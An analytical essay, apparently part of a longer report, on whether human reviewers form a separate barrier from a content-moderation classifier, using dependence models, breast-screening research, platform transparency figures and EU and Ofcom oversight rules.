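### When a reviewer has to agree

Complete dependence looks like the worst possible case. In the running example it predicts 200 misses, yet 280 harmful items get through.

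The missing 80 are the flagged items that reviewers passed as harmless. The table leaves them out because it counts only items that both the classifier and the reviewers miss. That would be the right count if the classifier's catch were final, but here reviewers can overrule it. The formulas in the table apply only after the classifier has failed. Swain and Guttmann have separate formulas for cases where the first task succeeds, but in those a higher level of dependence makes the second task more likely to succeed, so raising the level lowers the predicted number of errors of this kind.

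The right formula therefore depends on who can stop an item. Three rules applied to the two kinds of item in the earlier example give very different totals, even with the same miss rates and with reviewers still looking at everything.

| Rule for stopping an item | Harmful items getting through, per 1,000 | Total if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier or reviewer can stop it | 50 | 17 |
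| Reviewer alone decides | 95 | 95 |
| Classifier and reviewer must both agree | 226 | 258 |

Breast screening uses the middle rule, since the program only advises and the reader always makes the final decision. In the last row, overlapping failures reduce the total. If the classifier and reviewer must agree to stop an item, it gets through when either misses it, so missing the same items does less damage than missing different ones. Making them fail on different items therefore helps under the first rule but hurts under the third, if their separate miss rates stay the same.

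### How far to trust the levels

One objection is that the five levels are made up. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the percentages, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Swain and Guttmann were open about how much of their handbook rested on judgement. They wanted analysts to use real data wherever it existed, and hoped that others would "verify our speculations".

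Yang and Park have begun to measure dependence with student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions range from about 20% to 100% dependence, all above the handbook's moderate level. The figures are preliminary and deserve little weight. Each comes from 12 to 16 simulator runs, with only one or two in which both actions failed. The list includes only pairs with at least one such run, which probably pushes the estimates up. The calculation also relies on a basic error rate of 0.001 borrowed from another method.

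Specialists disagree about how often to assume dependence. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, a guide to a different nuclear method, starts from the premise that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often. In 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model for assessing how the first failure changes the circumstances in which people perform later actions.

Defenders of measured dependence can reply that counting barriers also requires a judgement about dependence. An analyst who counts one barrier in effect sets dependence at 100%, and one who counts two independent barriers sets it at 0%, usually without giving a reason. If the analyst states a level of dependence, others can at least challenge it.

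An analyst can also report a range. In the running example, the number of items that both the classifier and the reviewer miss rises from 29 at low dependence to 110 at high dependence. That range is too wide for choosing between two suppliers of moderation services, but it shows that an estimate of 20 is probably too optimistic. This seems a reasonable use of the dependence levels if readers don't mistake them for measurements.

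### Getting the data

Estimating covariance doesn't require expert guesses, but it does require data that few operators are likely to have. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the level of dependence is hard even for software, where engineers can run both programs on as many test inputs as they like. An operator of a moderation system would need a reviewer's decision on each item in a set of harmful items, including many that the classifier missed.

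Random sampling is a slow way to collect harmful items that the classifier missed. In the running example, the classifier did not flag 990,000 items, of which 200, or 1 in 4,950, are harmful. Finding 100 of those would mean checking about 495,000 items.

Measuring the covariance also requires knowing which items are harmful. The trial that Alberdi and colleagues analysed used known cancers. On a platform, the verdict usually comes from another person, who may make the same mistakes as the reviewers. Items that everyone misjudges would then never enter the data, and the covariance would look smaller than it is.

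An operator can estimate how often both safeguards miss, without calculating the covariance, by multiplying the classifier's miss rate by the reviewers' miss rate on items the classifier missed. To measure the second rate, the operator could collect harmful items that scored low but were found another way, such as through a user report or an outside referral, and put them into the review queue unannounced. If reviewers' true miss rate on such items were 27.5%, a test with 100 of them would usually give a rate within about 9 percentage points of that figure.

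The test is biased, because items that somebody noticed are probably easier to spot than items that nobody noticed. It also doesn't measure the classifier's own miss rate, which has to be estimated by sampling. But it needs few resources and would quickly show whether reviewers do much worse on the items the classifier misses. Past incidents can also supply some evidence if the operator has kept the right records.

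### Items that never reach a reviewer

The most serious objection is that both methods were designed for people who see the case. The reader in breast screening examines every film, and the handbook's checker checks a colleague's work, but a reviewer who receives only flagged cases never sees the ones the classifier missed.

This can reverse the practical advice. In the screening example, readers missed 18% of easy cancers and 90% of difficult ones when the program failed. If readers saw only the films the program had marked, both figures would be 100%, and the overall miss rate in ordinary screening would rise from 18.9% to 24.5%. Improving the program tenfold on difficult cancers would then lower the overall rate to 22.3%, while the same improvement on easy cancers would lower it to 19.6%. Easy cancers become the better target because readers no longer catch those the program misses. A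 moderation team that took its priorities from the screening research without checking what its own reviewers see could spend its money on the wrong kind of item.

One reply is to add the missing step to the calculation. Let v be the chance that an item the classifier missed reaches a reviewer by some other route, and r the chance that the reviewer then misses it. The chance that human review fails, given that the classifier has failed, is

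1 − v × (1 − r).

If v is 0, this equals 1, and review fails whenever the classifier misses an item, as the one-barrier view predicts. If v is 1, it equals r, as in the example where reviewers see everything. Suppose user reports bring reviewers 50 of the 200 items the classifier missed in the running example, so v is 0.25. If reviewers miss 30% of those 50, they stop 35. The chance that review fails after a classifier miss is then 0.825, and the number of harmful items getting through falls from 280 to 245.

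This reply works, but it means that an analyst should first count how many of the missed items reviewers see. That count matters more than a careful study of the reviewers' judgement because, with v at 0.25, even perfect reviewers would leave 150 of the 200 items in place.

It also shows a gap in the handbook's scale. Swain and Guttmann put no level between high and complete dependence because they judged that it would make little difference to the result. In the running example, the classifier misses 200 items. Review would also miss 110 of them under high dependence (a failure rate of 0.55) and all 200 under complete dependence (a failure rate of 1). A service whose reviewers see some, but not many, of the items the classifier misses would fall between these levels, so its estimate has to come from v and r instead.

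## The case for counting human review as a separate barrier

The calculations so far measure reviewers' performance by how much harm gets through. People who see human review as a separate safeguard can accept the results and still object that this measure leaves out much of a reviewer's job, which is to stop a service from punishing users who have broken no rule.

### What a person adds to a score

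A human reviewer can consider information beyond the signals a classifier was designed to use. "I'm going to kill you" might be a threat or a joking reply to a friend who gave away a surprise party, and often only the surrounding messages show which. OpenAI uses reviewers partly because its software can misread intent in this way. A reviewer may also know about news or policy changes that came after the classifier's training data were collected.

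Reviewers can overrule the software too, for example by dismissing a flagged case.

Cases can also reach reviewers without a flag from the classifier. Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of U2U code*, which covers services that carry users' posts, recommends that a provider treat a complaint about possibly illegal content as a reason to review that content, unless the complaint is manifestly unfounded. A reviewer who receives such a complaint can remove an item that the classifier scored near zero. The user detects the problem, the reviewer decides and the removal tool acts, so together they form a complete barrier without the classifier.

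This is a good argument against the claim that reviewers are always just the second half of a classifier. But the barrier is separate only because of the complaint, and a reviewer who works solely from the flagged queue has no complaint to work from. The recommendation also doesn't require a person to do the review, and Meta lets its software settle some user reports.

People and software may well fail for different reasons, but this is a weaker argument for counting human review as a separate barrier, because they can still tend to fail on the same items. In the breast screening trial, readers were more likely to miss the cancers that the program missed, even though they hadn't seen its marks.

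### Missed harm and wrongful enforcement

Whether these abilities make review a barrier depends on the threat. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) summarises advice from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a professional body, that the elements of a barrier must be specific to a threat and independent of anything else that protects against it. A barrier that relies on people should also have a clear description of what event starts the task, what it involves and when it is complete.

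Moderation faces at least two threats. One is missed harm, where a harmful item gets through. Another is wrongful enforcement, where a service removes a harmless item or penalises the person who posted it.

In wrongful enforcement, the classifier's false alarm is the threat, so the classifier isn't a barrier. The false alarm starts the reviewer's task by putting a harmless item in the queue. The reviewer checks the item against the policy and ends the task by releasing it. The reviewer can detect the mistake, decide and act without further help from the classifier.

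In the running example, the classifier flags 9,200 harmless items. If reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of these flags, the service penalises 460 items and releases the other 8,740. Each wrong flag is a demand on the reviewers, and they fail on 1 demand in 20. That is within Bridges and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10, so these reviewers would be reliable enough if the operator could prove the figure.

When the classifier fails to flag a harmful item, nothing prompts a human review, so the reviewers cannot catch the 200 harmful items below the threshold. They also release 80 harmful items that the classifier flagged. The service would therefore miss less harm if it removed every flagged item and employed no reviewers.

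The table compares these two arrangements with a third, in which the service keeps its reviewers and lowers the threshold. With the lower threshold, the classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful items and 30,000 harmless ones (both figures are invented), and the reviewers are as accurate as before.

| Arrangement | Harmful items getting through | Harmless items penalised | Items reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
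| Original threshold, automatic removal | 200 | 9,200 | 0 |
| Original threshold, human review | 280 | 460 | 10,000 |
| Lower threshold, human review | 190 | 1,500 | 30,900 |

At the original threshold, review lets 80 more harmful items through and spares 8,740 harmless ones. It cuts the share of penalised items that are harmless from 92% to 39%. That share is still high, even though reviewers are right about 95% of harmless items, because harmless items make up so much of the queue.

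The last row gives the best argument that reviewers also help reduce missed harm. Because they catch most false alarms, the service can use a more sensitive classifier. It then misses less harm and makes fewer wrongful removals than it would with automatic removal at the original threshold. Ofcom's rules on matching known images, described below, allow for this, since a provider should consider how well it can identify false positives when deciding how sensitive to make its software.

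The improvement comes from better detection, though, and the 100 harmful items that remain unflagged never reach a reviewer. The improvement also depends on reviewers staying as accurate when they have three times the work and only 2.9% of the items in their queue are harmful, down from 8%.

Review protects users from wrongful enforcement only if the service waits for it before acting. Facebook makes most of its EU removals automatically, and for most of those posts an appeal is probably the first chance for a person to correct a mistake. An appeal comes after the penalty, so it is a mitigation barrier, and it helps only people who use it. Anthropic received about one appeal for every 29 accounts it banned in the first half of 2026. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, but these figures don't show how many of them never did.

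### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to this article.

The company that provides a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. Automation bias can also mean assuming that an item is harmless because the system didn't flag it. The article's wording fits that case less well, although it separately requires that overseers be able to monitor the system for anomalies and unexpected performance.

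The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces from a distance. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the rule is considered disproportionate.

Requiring two people to agree protects against wrongful enforcement. Suppose the service in the running example, at its original threshold, applied this rule to its flagged items. If each reviewer wrongly upheld 5% of the harmless items and their mistakes were independent, the number penalised would fall from 460 to 23. At the nuclear handbook's moderate level of dependence it would be about 85, and at the high level about 240. Article 14's requirement that the two people act "separately" should help keep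 dependence low.

Under the rule, the service would miss more harmful items. If each reviewer independently confirmed 90% of the flagged harmful items, the service would stop 648 of them, down from 720. Two reviewers are also no better than one at finding a person the system failed to identify.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Even after these dates, the article will rarely apply to moderation systems, because the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses does not include content moderation. It is more useful as evidence of what lawmakers expect from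 human oversight.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act covers complaints about platforms' decisions. The text, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires suitably qualified people to supervise decisions on these complaints and forbids platforms to leave them entirely to software. Staff could supervise without studying every complaint from the beginning, so an investigator would still have to ask what they did.

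Article 20(6) covers complaints about posts left up as well as posts removed, so it can help against both threats, but only after someone notices the mistake and complains. Delay may also make a correct decision much less useful, for example when an appeal over a post advertising next week's meeting takes six months. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a 2026 written question about how the Commission enforces these rules, cites a report that proceedings often went without a decision for more than 90 or 180 days.

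### Ofcom's rules on reviewing detected images

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) deal more directly with how much of a machine's output people should check. They recommend that certain services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those in a database. One version, perceptual matching, also finds near-copies, and a provider can make it stricter or looser much as it would move a threshold.

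Human moderators should review "an appropriate proportion" of the content that the software detects, but Ofcom sets no percentage. A provider should consider how far it can trust the matches, how severe the harm could be and what a wrong decision would do to the person who posted the image. If it is confident enough in a match, it may take the image down without review. The first time an image matches a fingerprint that nobody has verified, the provider should treat the match only as a reason to investigate.

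Ofcom lists this human review among the safeguards for users' freedom of expression and privacy, so its main purpose is to prevent wrongful enforcement.

Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) calls human oversight "an essential and well-recognised safeguard" for accurate and fair moderation. It recommends more review when a provider has set its software to catch as much as possible, because this makes false matches more likely. Less review may be appropriate when matches are reliable and waiting for a person would delay removal.

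The guidance also describes quality assurance, in which people recheck a sample of decisions to find out how well the whole system works. These checks are likely to include content that the software missed and that was found through user reports, complaints or sampling. A provider can learn from them that its software is missing things, but they aren't meant to decide individual cases as they arise, so they don't add a barrier for each missed image.

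Engineers and regulators use the word "safeguard" differently. For McLeod and Randle, a safeguard supports a barrier but is not reliable enough to be a primary control. Quality assurance fits that description. Ofcom uses the word for both quality assurance and moderators' decisions about whether an image stays up, but a moderator making those decisions may be a full barrier against wrongful enforcement.

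Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the date the new measures would come into force. By late October, Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of two adult services. The programme is mainly about whether services use hash matching.

The government has since put a broader set of measures before Parliament. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a ministerial statement of 16 November (Murray, 2026), says the measures recommend technology to detect child sexual abuse images that nobody has previously identified. The measures are not in force, and Parliament has 40 days to object. Nobody will have checked these images before, so by the reasoning in Ofcom's guidance, detecting them would usually call for more human review.

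Ofcom has been less willing to require human moderators to look for harm. In November it dropped a plan to require them for livestreams because it was "uncertain" whether this would be effective, according to LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams*. Andy Burrows, who runs the online safety charity the Molly Rose Foundation, called the decision "astonishing". A moderator who watches a stream can notice harm without waiting for a flag, so the plan might have added a real second barrier against missed harm. Ofcom kept a requirement for platforms to let users report imminent physical harm during a livestream, which depends on a viewer making a report.

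### Green's criticism

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules like these work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two main problems. First, people don't oversee algorithms as well as the policies assume. Research finds that they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and also override good advice. Second, the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a questionable algorithm by saying that an official has the final word, then blame the official when something goes wrong.

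Green wrote about governments, but his criticism also applies to the running example. The classifier is wrong about 92% of the items it flags, and few people would let it penalise users by itself. The service can defend using it because reviewers check the flags, but that defence depends on their 5% error rate. If reviewers upheld half of the false alarms, the service would penalise 4,600 harmless items. An operator that has never measured this rate doesn't know whether the defence holds.

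Article 14 seems open to the same criticism. People can know about automation bias and still be subject to it, so a company might meet the awareness requirement without improving anyone's decisions. McLeod and Randle describe a similar problem in industry, where organisations often have unrealistic expectations of what people will do when a barrier has to work. Barrier equipment typically has a specified standard of performance, but bow ties rarely specify one for people.

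Defenders of human review should concede that an untested reviewer deserves little credit. Green himself wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. Moderation is a fairly good place to collect that evidence, because reviewers make many similar decisions and an operator can test them repeatedly. The operator can then claim that reviewers uphold no more than 5% of false alarms, and others can check that claim.

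*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that reviewers have a button to override the software. To find out whether they use it when they should, an operator could put 400 harmless items that resemble real false alarms into the flagged queue without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers upheld 20 of those flags, their estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 2 percentage points. That would be decent evidence of a barrier against wrongful enforcement, but the test would not cover harmful items that nobody flagged.

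Defenders can also point out that poor review may be better than none. Reviewers who upheld half of the 9,200 false alarms would still save the other 4,600 harmless items from automatic removal.

This is true as long as having reviewers doesn't change how the service uses its classifier. But suppose the service lowers its threshold because it trusts them, and the classifier now flags 30,000 harmless items. If the reviewers uphold half of those flags, the service penalises 15,000 harmless items, compared with 9,200 at the original threshold without reviewers. The reviewers would have to wrongly uphold fewer than about 31% of the flags to bring the total below 9,200, so the operator should measure their error rate before it lowers the threshold.

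## Do reviewers see harmful items the classifier missed?

The three views first disagree about the 200 harmful items that the classifier in the running example didn't flag. The example assumed that no reviewer sees them, but on a real service some will reach a reviewer, usually because a user reports them. Human review can make up for the classifier's misses only when they reach a reviewer. Platforms publish a good deal about how they find the content they act on, but much less about the harm that nobody found.

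### Where enforcement starts

YouTube removed 9.46 million videos in one quarter, according to a March 2025 version of Google's *Transparency Report*. Automated flagging first detected 96.5% of them, users 2.8%, outside organisations 0.7%, and government agencies a single video. TikTok's EU reporting for the first half of 2026 lists about 104 million removed uploads, 94.1% of them removed without human review, according to the trade site Social Media Today.

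Since July 2025, EU rules have required the largest platforms to publish such figures in a common format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives their counts for six platforms, with the last column calculated from the other three.

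| Platform | Actions on own initiative | Actions after users' notices | Actions after trusted flaggers' notices | Actions after users' notices, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 155,213 | 1,116 | 9 |
| Instagram | 55.92 million | 89,275 | 476 | 16 |
| TikTok | 258.69 million | 95,993 | 120 | 4 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 29.95 million | 418,761 | 84 | 138 |
| X | 20.87 million | 388,095 | 922 | 183 |
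| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 2,961 | 407 | 1.5 |

These columns don't cleanly separate software from people. Actions on a platform's own initiative can come from its moderators as well as its classifiers. The notices are formal notices of illegal content, but people also report posts for breaking a platform's own rules, as someone did in a TikTok harassment case in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026). Some platforms may count action on those reports as their own initiative.

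Platforms must also log each action in an EU database, and the counts there can differ greatly from those in their reports. Snapchat counted 2,961 actions after users' notices in its report but 1.76 million in the database, about 72% of all the actions it logged there. Depending on the source, an analyst could conclude that users start almost none of Snapchat's enforcement or most of it. Trujillo and colleagues advise against large-scale comparisons without further checks, which seems right.

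Some platforms don't act on most of the items that users report as illegal. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that for every 100 items reported, Facebook took 9 actions, Instagram 19, YouTube 53 and X 64. A low figure could mean that users report a lot of harmless material or that the platform wrongly rejects good reports, and the counts don't show which.

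The mix also changes when a platform changes its policy. Meta now looks proactively only for violations of its most serious policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. For its less serious policies, user reports presumably matter more than before.

### What a proactive rate leaves out

Many platforms quote a "proactive rate", the share of the content they acted on that they found before anyone reported it. TikTok's was 99.1% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to the South African news site IT-Online. Software alone detected and removed 87% of the videos, so at least 12% of all removals counted as proactive even though people had some part in them.

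Suppose that in the running example, users now report 100 of the 200 harmful items the classifier missed, and reviewers confirm that 90 of those 100 are harmful.

| | Nobody reports anything | Users report 100 missed items |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items stopped | 720 | 810 |
| Stopped without a user report | 720 | 720 |
| Proactive rate | 100% | 89% |
| Harmful items getting through | 280 | 190 |

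The service stops more harm in the second column, but its proactive rate is lower. In the first column, the rate would stay at 100% even if the classifier found only ten harmful items, as long as nobody reported the rest.

Rosen (2021), then Meta's head of integrity, made the same point about the company's own figures in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He reported that Meta's proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He was defending the company against press reports and wanted readers to judge it on prevalence instead.

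The EU reports contain a measure that ought to help. Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier finds, so it equals one minus the miss rate. It is 0.8 in the running example. Facebook reported 0.52 for the second half of 2025, Instagram 0.73, TikTok 0.94, Snapchat 0.95 and X 0.99. YouTube reported 0.0015 for users' videos, alongside an accuracy of 98.9%. (High accuracy means little when harm is rare. If 1% of items are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.)

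Recall depends on how a platform finds the harmful items it counts, so these numbers don't show that X's classifiers miss far less than Facebook's. If the operator in the second column counted only the 810 harmful items it had confirmed, it would calculate its recall as 720 out of 810, or 89%. With no user reports, it would calculate 100%. A platform that searches harder for its own misses will therefore tend to publish a lower figure, and Facebook's 0.52 may partly reflect better measurement.

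### Reviewing a random sample

To find harmful items the classifier missed, people need to check items chosen regardless of how suspicious they look. Meta estimates the prevalence of harmful content by having people label the content in samples of views on Facebook and Instagram. Two people may label the same sample, with a third to settle any disagreement. Google calculates YouTube's "violative view rate" similarly, by sending a sample of viewed videos to reviewers. A low classifier score doesn't keep an item out of these samples, so they can contain harm that both the classifier and users missed.

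Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the latest figures. Violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, about 0.05 percentage points more than at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. Adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views after Meta used large language models to close gaps in enforcement.

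Prevalence measures how often people see harmful content, but an investigator usually wants to know which part of the system let it through. A view of a harmful post counts whether the classifier missed the post, a reviewer approved it, or the service removed it an hour later. To separate these cases, an operator has to match each harmful item in the sample with its classifier score and review history. In the running example, a random sample of 100,000 items would contain about 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier would have missed about 20. If the logs showed that reviewers had opened 10 of those 20, the operator could estimate that reviewers see half of the harmful items the classifier misses, give or take about 22 percentage points.

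That is a lot of labelling for a rough answer. Pinterest has a cheaper method, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe in detail. The company uses its classifiers' risk scores to make suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, then corrects for this. If C is an item's number of views, p its chance of selection on each draw, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

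estimated prevalence = sum of (C × Y / p) ÷ sum of (C / p),

where both sums run over the sample. Dividing by p gives more weight to items that were unlikely to enter the sample. Every item keeps some chance of selection, so the scores affect how precise the estimate is without biasing it. At the same labelling cost, violations made up 6 to 11 times as much of the sample as they did when Pinterest weighted it by views alone.

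This weighted method can give a better estimate of total harm than a plain random sample, but a worse estimate of what the classifier missed. Suppose, as a simplified version, that the operator in the running example checks 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged items. It would find about 400 harmful items among the flagged ones but only about one among the unflagged ones, and that one would represent 198 items on the service. A plain random sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten harmful items, but two of them would be misses.

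All these estimates also depend on who labels the samples. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples. Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples and checks the model against experts' decisions. The model is separate from the classifiers that enforce the rules, which helps, but it may still do poorly on the same material.

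### Rare and severe harms

Sampling works best for common violations. When Meta finds too few examples to estimate a rate, it publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda in its own example. If a random sample of n views contains no violations, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so a sample of just 7,500 clean views would be enough to claim 0.04%. On a service with 10 billion views, a rate within that limit could still mean up to 4 million views of terrorist propaganda.

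A larger sample can still miss rare harms. If a harm appears in 1 of every 10 million views, a sample of 100,000 views has about a 1% chance of including it. Weighting the sample by risk score won't help much if the classifier doesn't recognise the harm, because the item will have a low score and little chance of being selected.

Counting views also gives little weight to some very serious items. A threat that only its target reads counts as one view, whatever happens afterwards. Meta's measure excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. A low prevalence figure is therefore decent evidence that most users rarely see a common kind of violation, but it is poor evidence that nobody is using the service to groom a child or plan an attack.

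User reports don't reliably catch the harmful items a classifier misses. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of harmful content on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. They point out that people under-report many harms, that some users don't report harmful content because they were looking for it, and that rare categories produce too few reports to monitor.

### How unflagged harm stays out of the training data

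Meta trains classifiers on reviewers' decisions, a common practice according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. YouTube says machine learning helps it find content similar to what it has already removed. This approach works well for harm that resembles past removals, but successive versions of the classifier can keep missing other harm.

Suppose 50 of the 200 unflagged items in the running example advertise drugs with a new code word. They all score low, so they don't enter the review queue and no reviewer labels them. The next version of the classifier trains on reviewers' decisions about the 10,000 flagged items. None of those items contains the code word, so the new version will probably also give low scores to posts that use it, and they won't reach the queue either.

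Some operators may also label items "harmless" for training if nobody flagged or reported them. The classifier would then train on 50 drug advertisements labeled "harmless", which is worse than not training on them at all.

Testing may not expose the gap. If the operator tests the new version on items that reviewers have already judged, the test set has no posts with the code word either. The classifier can score better on this test and still miss the same advertisements.

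A classifier may still catch advertisements that use the new code word by generalising from older drug advertisements, and a language model that applies a written policy, like the one Pinterest uses for labelling, doesn't need a reviewer to have seen it before. An operator can also collect labels from outside the queue, although random checks of unflagged items would turn up very few harmful ones.

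Reviewers can find missed items with much less work by checking user reports. At Facebook's rate of 9 actions per 100 reported items, they would have to open about 1,000 reports to confirm 90 harmful items. If the operator adds those 90 to the training data, the next version of the classifier may catch similar items without a report. But buyers who understand the code word have little reason to report this advertisement, so it could go unreported and the retrained classifier could still miss it.

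### When a user report bypasses the classifier

In the extended example, 190 harmful items got through. Reviewers released 80 that the classifier had flagged and 10 that users had reported, and no reviewer saw the other 100. Half of the classifier's misses reached a reviewer (v = 0.5), and reviewers missed a tenth of those (r = 0.1), so the probability that human review failed to catch an item the classifier missed was 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

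This improvement depends on whether a classifier can stop a report from reaching a reviewer. Snapchat reviews all notices from trusted flaggers without automated means. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, had not used automated means for notices of illegal content by the end of 2025. YouTube says human reviewers check the content its users flag. If these descriptions are accurate, a low classifier score shouldn't keep a report from reaching a person.

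Other arrangements are less clear. TikTok says "we review the content" when users report a video, which could mean review by a person or a program. Meta uses technology to settle some user reports and ranks the items waiting for review partly by how likely they are to break a rule. If the classifier that missed a harmful item also estimates that likelihood, it can rank the item too low after a user reports it.

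Suppose software in the extended example closes reports about very low-scoring items, so reviewers never see 60 of the 100 harmful items that users reported. They see the other 40 and confirm 36, so 244 harmful items get through. An analyst who checked only that users could report posts and that people reviewed reports would have expected 190. Ranking reports by score does less damage than closing them, though a report about a low-scoring item may wait a long time.

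The classifier and the users can also miss the same harmful items without sharing any software. For example, coded language may fool both. A poor reporting tool can make user reporting less effective for every kind of harm. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's tools for reporting illegal content don't comply with EU law, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

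Meta limits the spread of posts that its software rates as likely violations, so a harmful post with a low score keeps its full audience. This can help Meta catch the miss, because more people have a chance to report the post, but more people also see it.

An operator can test the route directly by choosing known harmful items that the classifier scored low, reporting them from ordinary accounts, and checking the logs to see how many reviewers opened. If reviewers opened nearly all of them, the route would be independent of the classifier in the way that matters most here. The operator would still need to measure how often real users report such items.

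### What follows for the three views

The classifier and its reviewers count as one barrier on any service, or for any kind of harm, where reviewers see only items the classifier flags. The small share of actions that follow users' notices, such as 9 in 10,000 on Facebook, doesn't show that most moderation works this way. If a service has 1,000,000 harmful items, its classifier might catch 990,000 and users might report 5,000 of the remaining 10,000. Assuming reviewers make no mistakes, those reports would lead to only 0.5% of all actions, but reviewers would see half of what the classifier missed.

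The case for measured dependence is the strongest, because the disagreement is about the value of v, which an operator can estimate. In the extended example, the failure rate of 0.55 happens to equal the rate the nuclear handbook gives for "high" dependence when a reviewer misses one item in ten. But none of the published figures above gives v for a real platform. A single average could also mislead, since users may report nearly all public insults but almost nothing in a closed group whose members approve of the content. An analyst without data on the relevant kind of harm should use a wide range for v, including zero unless there is evidence that reports reach a person.

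Human review adds a second barrier against missed harm, but only where a report can reach a reviewer regardless of the classifier's score. With the 100 reports in the example, that barrier stops 90 of the 200 harmful items the classifier missed. It therefore fails on 55% of its demands, far above Bridges and colleagues' limit of 10%.

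## Does a flag change the reviewer's judgement?

For human review to be a second barrier, reviewers must see the items the classifier missed and judge them without being swayed by its score. In the extended example, users reported 100 of the 200 harmful items that the classifier had missed, and reviewers stopped 90 of them. This assumes that reviewers judge a reported post just as well when they can see the classifier's near-zero score. If the low score doubled their miss rate from 10% to 20%, they would stop 80, and the total number of harmful items getting through would rise from 190 to 200.

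Reviewers show automation bias when they follow a wrong flag or trust the lack of one. This is easy to confuse with the overlap described earlier, in which people and programs find the same items hard. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare judgements of the same items with and without the machine's advice. Most experiments that do this come from medicine, and several of the most useful are about breast screening.

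### Wrong flags and misleading silence

*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) uses a distinction from aviation research between errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite better evidence against it, as when a reviewer upholds a false alarm because the classifier raised it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a reviewer lets a reported threat through because its score was low.

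When reviewers follow wrong flags, review becomes a weaker barrier against wrongful enforcement. The classifier in the running example flags 9,200 harmless items, so each extra percentage point of these that reviewers wrongly uphold means 92 more wrongful penalties. Assuming that unflagged items are harmless weakens review as a barrier against missed harm, but only if reviewers see unflagged items.

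The lack of a warning about part of a flagged item can also mislead a reviewer. A classifier may flag a post as spam when the post also contains a threat, or a tool may highlight a slur but not the coded threat beside it. The reviewer can see the whole post but may check only what the machine flagged.

People make these errors even when they have good reason not to. In laboratory experiments that Alberdi and colleagues review, students monitored simulated aircraft instruments with an automated aid. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes failed and that the instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

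### Why "over-reliance" is too simple

Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency, the usual explanation, is only one of several causes, and that a person can make more errors with a machine they don't trust. Better training might fix the problem if the only cause were complacency, where people trust the machine too much and stop checking.

They propose three ways a computer aid could make someone miss more. The person may search less thoroughly, or may notice something suspicious but treat the lack of an alert as evidence that it is harmless. The person may also start to require stronger signs before acting without an alert, perhaps without realising it.

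Some of this is rational. In the running example, 8% of flagged items are harmful, compared with about 1 in 4,950 unflagged ones. A reviewer who knew these rates should use them when judging a borderline post. A radiologist has a similar reason to take the lack of a mark seriously, and also knows that a screening service can handle only a limited number of recalls. If the aid prompts more recalls, the radiologist may compensate by recalling fewer patients whose films it left unmarked.

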